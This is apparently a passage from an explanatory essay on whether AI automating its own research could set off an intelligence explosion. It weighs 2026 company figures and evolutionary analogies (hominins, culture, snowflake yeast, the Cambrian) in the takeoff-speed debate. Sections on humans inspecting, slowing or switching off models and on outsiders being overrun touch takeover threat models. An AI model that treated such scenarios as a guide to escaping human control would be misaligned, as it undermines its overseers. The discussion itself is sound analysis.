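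Another difference between the printing press and AI is closer to one of kind. A printed book does nothing until somebody reads it, and raising a reader takes years, whereas copying an artificial researcher takes only a spare computer. But this advantage is complete only when AI can do every part of the research. Eth and Davidson point out that people would matter less and less as AI took over more of the work. Once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the last 5 per cent, which get about 20 times as much human effort as before. AI could therefore be both a tool and an inventor in the same laboratory for years.

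### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will remain a tool. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for several decades, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and banks will be slow to trust AI with decisions that can kill or bankrupt people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should be.

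They are also sceptical that AI would speed up the invention of methods. The number of AI papers has grown exponentially, but they see no sign that the number of new ideas has kept pace. They think this is because researchers tend to work on whatever is popular, and a million artificial researchers might do the same.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes the opposite future, in which an AI company uses its own systems for AI research and superhuman systems follow within about a year. Davidson and Houlden consider this pace towards the fast end of what is plausible. In their model, a faster intelligence explosion has about a 20 per cent chance.

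In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and the AI 2027 team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people had already adopted chatbots exceptionally fast, and that many professionals used them without waiting for their employers' approval. They also saw no good reason to believe in a strict speed limit on AI progress. In a joint article later that year, members of both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when anyone will build strong AGI.

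The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly hospitals and factories will adopt AI, but weaker evidence about AI research. A company that develops an AI system can use it the same day, without persuading a customer or rebuilding a factory. Figures from 2026 are consistent with both claims. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. Meanwhile, OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own. Willison (2026) describes the chart as showing a rise from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August.

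### What AI did for AI research in 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, work at the company, which makes the Claude models, looked like work at any other technology company until 2023. Staff then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Most figures on how much difference this has made come from AI companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of the figures below.

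| Measure | Finding | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI, in the opinion of Anthropic's researchers | about 4 times | Anthropic, on itself |
| Speed-up from AI, in the opinion of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a survey by METR |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as much | Anthropic, on itself |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic, on itself |
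| Share of research computing that OpenAI uses for coding by AI | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI, on itself |
| Daily spending on coding agents, median OpenAI researcher | near $0 in February, about $600 in late August | OpenAI, on itself |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic, on itself |

The last row comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

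These numbers show that the companies use AI heavily, but not that research goes faster. Spending and computing power are inputs to research, and more code may be longer code or code for less important projects. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging how much they help. Anthropic itself reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

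Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases prove little, but they fit the companies' own tests, in which AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better when a computer can score the result, but often fail at complicated debugging. Choosing questions and judging answers may be the last parts of research that people hand over to AI.

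Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Across past models, training with about 2.7 times as much computing power went with a score roughly 6.5 points higher. They assume that making software 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect and, based on recent growth rates, takes 2.7 times as much research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if a 6.5-point rise makes research about 2.7 times as productive, which is a gain in productivity of about 15 per cent per point.

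They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's researchers really work four times as fast now, each point has added about 9 per cent to their speed. To reach 15 per cent a point, the researchers would have to work more than nine times as fast.

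The true figure could be lower than 9 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold speed-up very likely an overestimate, and because faster work by people doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for. It could also be higher, because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. The calculation also combines one model's score with a survey about another, Claude Mythos Preview. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

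None of this conflicts with an r of 1.2, which would apply once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe the current loop, in which people still do much of the work. Their result is a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it is little evidence of what would happen after full automation.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, AI research can pass the threshold for a runaway before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can also progress quickly without passing it. In the table above, with r at 1.2, the second doubling of software takes only three days less than the first, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data. Anthropic's failure to find a twofold acceleration is therefore better evidence against a strong feedback effect to date than against a weak one that is growing.

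Forecasts differ widely. In an August 2025 survey by METR, participants estimated the chance that the computing power and software behind AI would together grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction). In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. More than 20 researchers wrote in a paper, reported by Exame in September, that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark and the METR panel answered different questions, and Clark's company has an interest in the answer, though he also knows its unpublished results.

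Politics could also slow the loop. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a company that cannot build data centres has to rely on software alone for improvements.

If AI does take over AI research, the resulting progress may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can check the answers, than in work that depends on judgement or messy practical detail. Machines would then invent better machines at an increasing rate while people still ran hospitals and negotiated treaties. That would be much stranger than printing, but it wouldn't yet be the Singularity in Vinge's sense, because people would still be better than machines at some kinds of thinking.

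## The rise of humans among the animals

The last time a cleverer kind of creature appeared on Earth was when humans themselves did, and Vinge looked there for his comparison.

### Trying things out in the head

Vinge based the comparison on how quickly creatures can solve problems. Animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. A species of hunter evolves a better instinct over many generations, as animals with worse instincts starve and those with better ones leave more young. A person can imagine digging a pit trap on one path or another and reject the worse idea without anyone going hungry. Vinge expected machines to run such imaginary trials much faster than people can.

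The gap in speed between humans and other animals was also why Vinge took a hard takeoff seriously in 2008. In an essay that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, he wrote that early humans could change things "orders of magnitude faster" than other animals, and that people might see a similar runaway if they built something equally far beyond themselves. He imagined a research group trying versions of a general theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours.

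Vinge did not quantify the comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If a generation lasts four years, that is 3,500 years, whereas a band of human hunters might learn a new kind of trap in one year. Machines that outpaced people by the same factor would make 40 years of human progress in about 100 hours, roughly the length Vinge gave for a hard takeoff.

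The calculation only works if those 40 years consist mainly of thinking. But people spend much of that time building things, growing things and waiting for results, which faster thought would only partly shorten. As further evidence, Vinge told Orban that the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in 2003, had reached nearly every vulnerable computer within about 20 minutes. But the worm only copied itself onto machines that already existed, so its speed is hardly any evidence of how fast a program can invent things.

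### Brains, tools and extinctions

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago. The table gives approximate dates and average brain volumes for chimpanzees, humans and several extinct relatives. Wrangham and Carmody used the same figures for *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* in their argument about cooking and brain growth.

| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume |
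|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | about 390 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | about 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.6 million years ago | 601 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | from 1.9 million years ago | 849 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | about 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | from 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ |

Technology did not advance in step with brain size. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old and predate large-brained hominins. The hand axe appeared about 1.76 million years ago, and hominins made recognisably similar ones for more than a million years while their brains grew by perhaps half.

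Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) that people already had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago. Farming began about 11,500 years ago, so people with brains this size have spent 96 per cent of their history as foragers. The industrial age makes up less than a thousandth of that history.

The brain's shape and wiring may have mattered as well as its size. Neubauer and his colleagues also found that the brain reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The anthropologist Richard Klein argued that a mutation around 50,000 years ago changed the brain's wiring and led to a burst of art, ornament and better tools. In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that these had appeared in Africa one by one over a much longer period. On either account,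 people with brains of modern size and shape lived for more than 20,000 years before anyone farmed.

The rise of humans was a disaster for large animals long before farming. According to Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky's review *Late Quaternary Extinctions* (2006), Australia lost 88 per cent of its genera of large mammals, South America 83 per cent and North America 72 per cent, while Africa lost only about a fifth. A common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside hominins and learned to avoid them, whereas animals elsewhere had no such experience when skilled hunters arrived. The climate was also changing, especially in the Americas, and researchers still disagree about how much of the loss this explains.

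New Zealand is a clearer case. Polynesians settled there around 1300, and within about two centuries they had wiped out all nine species of moa, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kilograms. Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014) concluded in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* that at most a few thousand people had done this.

Vinge was therefore right that humans could change the world faster than animals could adapt to them. But the moa hunters, who had boats, fire and dogs and knew how to use them, had brains no larger than those of people 300,000 years earlier. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of the modern humans who replaced them, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through Europe.

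### Large returns from small changes

Yudkowsky instead concludes from the fossils that fairly modest changes to brains brought very large gains in ability. Humans have been to the Moon with a brain roughly four times the size of a chimpanzee's, or three and a half times by the figures in the table.

He thinks most of the gain came from better organisation, which he compares to better algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain were enough to make an australopithecine think like a human, humans would probably have evolved sooner.

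Some genetic evidence supports calling the changes modest. Margaret Bakewell and colleagues compared human and chimpanzee genes, using the macaque to work out which version was older. National Geographic's *Chimps have more adaptive genetic changes than humans* reports that selection had favoured changes in a similar proportion of brain and nerve genes in both species. But a count of genes doesn't measure how much each change mattered.

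Yudkowsky next considers returns, meaning how much ability each further improvement brings. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour the brain that uses less energy, and brains should shrink as they become more efficient. Hominin brains grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Similarly, people who get more efficient light bulbs may spend more on lighting, because each unit of light costs less.

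He also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has come to dominate the others through better poison. But several other hominins did nearly catch up, and some survived until about 40,000 years ago. Their extinction may be part of the reason humans look so far ahead of other species.

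Yudkowsky then argues from natural selection, which produced steady gains in hominin brains even though it has no foresight and worked on them from outside. He concludes that a mind that could redesign itself should set off the runaway that Good described. In Eth and Davidson's formula for software, this amounts to claiming that r is at least 1. He expects such a mind either to stall early, because it is too weak to make useful improvements, or to take off.

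The claim that returns stayed high is less secure than the claim that humans ended up far ahead. Nobody can plot hominin intelligence over time, so Yudkowsky relies partly on a chart of brain size, though he thinks size was the smaller part of the change. Selection on brains may also have grown stronger over time, in which case steady progress would hide falling returns. He answers that a mutation with a very small advantage rarely spreads, so the benefit of each improvement cannot have fallen very far. He accepts that returns to larger brains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than people do now. But difficult births could have kept heads small even if larger brains would have been useful.

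### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, who defended the idea of accelerating growth against Garfinkel, has the best-known answer to this inference. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because natural selection never favoured those that were good at it. A chimpanzee benefits from finding fruit, climbing and managing its rivals, but a talent for engineering would not help it have more offspring. Once the way hominins lived made toolmaking and learning from others advantageous, selection favoured those abilities and they improved quickly.

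AI companies, by contrast, try to make useful systems from the start. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, with a slightly worse version of any powerful system arriving before the powerful one. Even his "slow" takeoff is very fast. He defines it as the world economy doubling within some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

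In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, illustrates Christiano's point with the example of a student who studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been studying something else. On this view, human technology jumped because it depended on abilities that had been improving for other reasons.

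Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) questions whether AI developers would do much better than natural selection. Developers too can overlook a simple and powerful idea for a long time. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging analysis of them in 1969. If developers adopt such an idea only when computers are much more powerful, the effect could be abrupt. They may also be unable to select for the abilities they want. If they instead train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skill carries over, the important abilities would again be a by-product. Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement.

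Shah answers that developers only need to keep judging systems by their usefulness, because even a clumsy search for useful systems should produce fairly continuous progress.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that the human case still shows that a small change to a mind can sometimes add many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. A limited number of genetic changes to an ape produced a creature that could do chemistry, law and nuclear physics, none of which its ancestors had needed.

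Christiano's argument does not refute that much. But that shows only that such changes exist, not whether developers would come upon one suddenly. Early, weak versions of the ability might already be useful, and companies would then notice them and improve them step by step. The human record is poor evidence on this because hominins were not looking for useful inventors, as companies would be.

### Cumulative culture

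In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their position among the animals mainly to cumulative culture (the knowledge that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on) rather than to individual brains. No one could work out all the ideas behind a forager's bow, poisons and clothing in one lifetime.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers later gathered and prepared nardoo themselves, but grew weaker as they ate it and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but didn't know their method of making it safe to eat. John King, another member of the expedition, went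 to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a related idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing gesture to find something.

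On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent. The children's brains were already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's, but at that age this gave them no overall advantage over chimpanzees on the physical tests. They were better at learning from other people, which would later let them acquire their other skills.

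The comparison was not quite fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that humans had tested both groups, so the children were tested by their own species and the apes were not. The children also had a parent with them, who might have given unconscious hints. This could explain some of the gap on the social tests, but not why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical ones, where the same conditions should also have helped them.

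Other animals have some culture. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a puzzle box that required several steps, and in three months none of them solved it. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to solve it. So chimpanzees can learn things from one another that they don't discover alone, but nobody has seen them build on what they learn to make anything like a bow.

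A small difference in how accurately skills are copied might account for much of this. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through 1/(1 − p) individuals on average before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals when p is 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Ngo cites simulations by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in which the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate. A modest change in the brain could then have had a huge effect, as Yudkowsky says, but by letting knowledge accumulate rather than by making each person far cleverer. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group keeps might still rise gradually as copying improves.

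Culture also fits the dates better than brain size does. People had modern brains long before technology began to change rapidly, and culture can explain the delay because knowledge had to accumulate first. A steadier climate and larger populations probably mattered too. But culture and brains can't be completely separated. Henrich himself argues that culture changed the genes, because once there was a lot worth learning, people who learned well had more children.

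### Whether AI has a similar bottleneck

If culture caused the human takeoff, an intelligence explosion would resemble it only if AI had yet to gain something like culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI has no such gain ahead of it. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems, which some people predict partly because human abilities made a similar leap.

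Pope points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Before culture, only genes could carry improvements forward, by a tiny amount each generation. He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, compared with one round of natural selection. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He concludes that humans advanced so quickly because culture preserved some of this learning, and that no sudden improvement in brains was necessary.

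AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put a great deal of computing power into one large model and keep the result. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power on tuning GPT-4, its leading model at the time, as on the final training run. He may have been wrong about the proportion, since a later estimate suggests that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments. But even if the company had learned nothing from those experiments, making full use of their computing power would have given it ten times as much useful computing power, not 100,000 times as much.

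The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a gene pool. The argument depends only on the gap being very large, which it surely was. But AI may have a similar bottleneck, contrary to the argument's assumption. A chatbot that works out something useful in one conversation often loses it when the conversation ends. If millions of copies could reliably pool what they learned, their progress might speed up a good deal, though developers can already collect some of those lessons for the next round of training.

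*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, questions whether anyone knows that culture caused the human takeoff. Humans today are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from earlier generations, but that doesn't show that this ability started the takeoff. Similarly, Chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but nobody would conclude that the breed began because its ancestors were harmless. The same objection applies to Herrmann's study of toddlers, which shows how humans differ from apes now but not which difference came first.

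Yudkowsky considered the cultural explanation ten years before Pope. If learning to share knowledge was a threshold that humans crossed once, later minds could not repeat the gain. He replied that humans may be only just over the threshold, since they pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills exactly. He also asked why printing brought such large gains if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit. Economists have found it hard to detect printing's effect on national income, which weakens that example. But software does have the advantage of accurate copying, which would make cultural accumulation faster among machines than it ever was among people.

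Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems did more AI research than people, or if they gathered their own training data much faster than scientists do. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human takeoff, because neither process would suddenly introduce a way of learning many thousands of times faster than the old one. If he is right, the case for or against an intelligence explosion would depend on measurements of AI research, and the history of apes would add little.

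### Intelligence explosions as social events

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the cultural explanation further. They apply the term "intelligence explosion" to several past events and argue that each consisted of a new kind of group beginning to think together, rather than of better individual brains. They say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language then let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored some of it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand what the whole system did for the economy.

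They expect AI to continue the series. Large language models learn from the written record of human exchange, and AI agents, programs that act on their own, can now split a task among copies of themselves and combine the results. The three therefore predict a society of billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents, and consider a single godlike machine very unlikely. They want designers to put as much effort into the agents' institutions as into the agents themselves, and want those institutions to have defined roles and checks on power.

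Part of the historical claim is disputed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Brains also grew during human evolution, so individuals probably changed along with their groups.

The evidence from AI supports two readings. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that encouraging this makes the answers more accurate. They take this as a sign that reasoning is social. But the debate happens inside one model, so the finding could equally show that a single machine can do work that used to take a group, which is closer to the picture they reject.

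Evans was also one of the four researchers who grouped large models with printing and markets and denied that they were becoming agents. The 2026 paper describes a future in which most minds are not biological. Both papers describe AI as growing out of human culture, but printing is not much of a guide to a society in which most minds are artificial.

A social explosion might be no gentler for outsiders. The moa died out because of what a human society knew, and they would have died out just the same if each hunter had been brilliant enough to work it all out alone. People would do better than the moa only if they remained members of the new society and had some power in it. Evans and colleagues assume that humans will keep a role and propose institutions to secure one, but the history they cite can't show that such institutions would last.

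### What other apes could not do

People are building their possible successors on purpose, but no ape set out to make humans or had any say in what they would be like. Vinge acknowledged this difference in 1993, when he wrote that "we are the initiators" and could set the starting conditions. Vinge (2010) added in *The Technological Singularity* that humans and the enhanced humans of the near future would have the advantage of moving first, and might be able to keep up with early events and influence them. AI systems also learn from what people have written, whereas chimpanzees left no records for early humans to learn from.

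People can also examine what they build. A developer can copy a model, test it on a thousand slight variations of the same problem, read every number inside it and switch it off. Apes could do nothing like this to the hominins around them. The advantage is limited, though, because developers can read the numbers without understanding them. Ngo notes that researchers have little idea what training changes inside a neural network, and this is one of his reasons for thinking that they could miss something important.

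Finally, people can choose the pace, at least in principle. Companies decide how much to spend and when to release a model, and governments can restrict both. Vinge doubted this would be enough to stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. But a delay might be possible even if a permanent ban is not. He told Orban that human choices would matter a good deal if the transition took years. If it took a hundred hours, people would have to do nearly all their inspecting and slowing down before it began.

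## Multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion

Vinge's other two comparisons are to the rise of multicellular life, when single cells joined to form bodies, and the Cambrian explosion of new animals. Both events are much older than the rise of humankind. Cells had formed simple bodies about a billion years before the Cambrian, but the two events are easy to confuse because every animal is multicellular.

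The two events also suggest different futures for people. Bodies originated when cells joined into larger organisms, and a Singularity like that would turn people into parts of something larger. In the Cambrian explosion, animals diversified into many kinds, so a Singularity like it would make people one kind of mind among many, or one of the kinds that died out.

### How separate organisms become one

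In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped the origin of multicellular bodies with other, similar events. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Two microbes merged into the complex cell that animals, plants and fungi have. Single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. In each of these major evolutionary transitions, units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

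Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, lists features that recur across major evolutionary transitions, though not every transition has all of them. The members of the new group achieve more together than they could apart, they divide the work, and something keeps them from competing with one another. Often the group also gains a new way to store and pass on information. For example, liver cells and nerve cells carry the same genes but switch on different ones, and dividing cells pass these settings on.

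Competition is the hardest problem. A cell that enjoys the protection of the group but spends all its energy on dividing will outbreed its more helpful neighbours. Helping can evolve anyway if it benefits relatives, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when. In the version that West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use, natural selection favours helping if

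r_h × B > r_o × C

Here B is the number of additional young that the help makes possible, and C is the number of its own young that the helper gives up. The helper's relatedness to the additional young is r_h, and its relatedness to its own young is r_o. In a clone both equal 1, so a cell should help whenever B is larger than C. In a termite colony with one faithful pair of parents, both equal a half and the result is the same. If the mother mates with many males, the additional young are the worker's half-siblings and r_h falls to a quarter. The worker would then have to raise more than two half-siblings for each of its own young that it gave up.

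West and colleagues found that permanent multicellular bodies evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division, which makes the body a clone. Slime moulds, whose bodies form from separate cells that crawl together, have only ever evolved temporary ones. Policing can also limit conflict within a group. Honeybee workers, for example, destroy eggs that other workers lay, but West and colleagues think such policing has played a limited part in most transitions.

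The complex cell formed from two unrelated microbes, so kinship could not have united them. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring and multiply only if their host does, so they gain nothing by harming it. This case is more relevant to AI than cooperation among relatives, because AI has no genetic kin.

West and colleagues consider a transition complete only if the members can no longer reproduce outside the group and there is hardly any conflict within it. They judge that human societies meet neither condition. Szathmáry, however, counts societies with language as a major transition, partly because language is a new way to pass on information.

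### Snowflake yeast

The biologist William Ratcliff told Zimmer (2012) that multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times. *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues, 2012) reports an attempt to produce another case in the laboratory. The researchers started with ten identical populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week they used a short spin in a centrifuge instead of letting the tubes stand. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so yeast that clumped was more likely to survive. After 60 days, branching clusters that look like snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

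The clusters form because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation can cause this, and snowflakes can evolve within a week. When a branch breaks off to start a new cluster, all its cells descend from the one at its base. The cells in a cluster are therefore nearly always clones, so the yeast does not need a mechanism for policing selfish cells.

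Selection then began to act on whole clusters. Ratcliff and colleagues gave some populations only five minutes to sink, and after 35 more transfers their clusters grew to more than twice the ancestral size before reproducing. In the original populations, more cells had also begun to kill themselves. A dead cell makes a weak point where a small branch can snap off, so a large cluster with some dead cells can produce more offspring. Ratcliff and colleagues consider this a simple division of labour, in which some cells die so that the cluster can reproduce.

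The experiment continued on a larger scale in 2018. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, selected 15 populations of snowflake yeast for size over 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. The five populations that could not use oxygen all evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and its volume increased 20,000-fold. The cells became longer and their branches tangled, so that a cluster held together even when individual bonds broke. The clusters were weaker than gelatine at the start and as tough as wood by the end. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because cells deep inside a large cluster can't get enough of it.

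One objection is that yeast has multicellular relatives and may have kept useful genes from a multicellular ancestor. But Ratcliff and his colleagues later got simple clusters from *Chlamydomonas*, a green alga with no known multicellular ancestor. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, a second species of yeast formed clusters in all ten populations within ten rounds, although single cells that exploited the clusters also survived.

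The first step towards a body therefore seems easy under the right conditions, but the later ones do not. Fossils from northern China show simple chains of cells 1.63 billion years ago, and large animals appeared roughly a billion years later. The palaeontologist Andrew Knoll counted only six groups that evolved complex bodies. The groups that form most easily also seem to be a worse foundation for lasting complexity than those that grow from a single cell. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that yeast cells that stick to any neighbour easily form large clusters, whereas snowflake yeast, which grow from a single cell, needed 400 to 600 transfers to reach a large size. By analogy, the fact that people can link thousands of AI agents in an afternoon is weak evidence that the agents will soon become a single mind.

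### What a cell gives up

A free-living yeast cell can keep dividing while its food lasts, and its line may continue indefinitely. In a human body, only the eggs and sperm have that chance. Every other cell dies with the body or, in most cases, much sooner. An adult replaces around 330 billion cells a day. Red blood cells discard their nucleus, and nearly all their genes with it, before they enter the bloodstream. Cancer begins when a body cell goes back to dividing independently of the body's needs, as a free-living cell does.

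In return, the cell gets food and shelter. It loses almost nothing in evolutionary terms, because the eggs and sperm carry copies of its genes. Most people, though, would probably not accept sterility and an early death just because an identical twin could pass on the same genes.

Vinge raised a similar worry about people who expand their own minds. He told Kevin Kelly that someone who became a million times greater would resemble their former self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg, and that this was "beginning to sound like death". Kelly said it sounded like birth, and Vinge agreed but said it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly.

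### The Cambrian explosion

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Before then, soft-bodied organisms known as the Ediacaran biota lived on the sea floor, many of them unlike any later animal. Burrows and small shells became common early in the Cambrian, and trilobites appeared about 521 million years ago. Most of the main animal body plans existed by about 508 million years ago, the age of the exceptionally well-preserved fossils in Canada's Burgess Shale. The explosion lasted about 20 to 25 million years, or about 10 million counting only its fastest phase.

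Michael Lee and colleagues (2013) estimated that arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, evolved faster during the Cambrian explosion than they did later. Their anatomy changed about four times as fast and their genes about five and a half times as fast, which ordinary evolution can still explain.

Researchers disagree about the cause:

- **Oxygen.** Large, active animals need a lot of it, and levels in the sea may have risen. The timing and size of the rise are uncertain.
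- **Genes.** Animals needed a set of genes that could build many kinds of body. In *The Cambrian Conundrum* (2011), Douglas Erwin and colleagues used genetic differences between living animals to date their common ancestor to nearly 800 million years ago. Much of the genetic equipment was probably ready long before the explosion, so it can't explain the timing.
- **Predators.** Once some animals hunted others, shells, burrows and speed became worth having, and hunters then had to find ways around them. The zoologist Andrew Parker argued that the first good eyes set this off.
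- **The fossil record.** Hard parts preserve better than soft ones, so some of the apparent burst may consist of older lineages becoming visible.

These explanations can be combined. Erik Sperling and colleagues (2013) found that carnivorous worms are scarcer on modern sea floors with little oxygen, which suggests that more oxygen may have mattered because it made hunting possible. Predation seems to best explain why the explosion was so abrupt, since each new kind of animal created opportunities and dangers for others.

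Something similar might happen with minds if several of the routes to superhuman intelligence succeed at once. By 2010 Vinge had added another route, "Digital Gaia", in which nearly every object contains tiny networked processors and sensors. He thought the coming era could produce as much variety in decades as the Cambrian did in millions of years. Compressing 20 million years into 20 would be a millionfold speed-up. Nothing about the Cambrian supports that figure, so it has to be justified by an argument about how fast machines can be designed.

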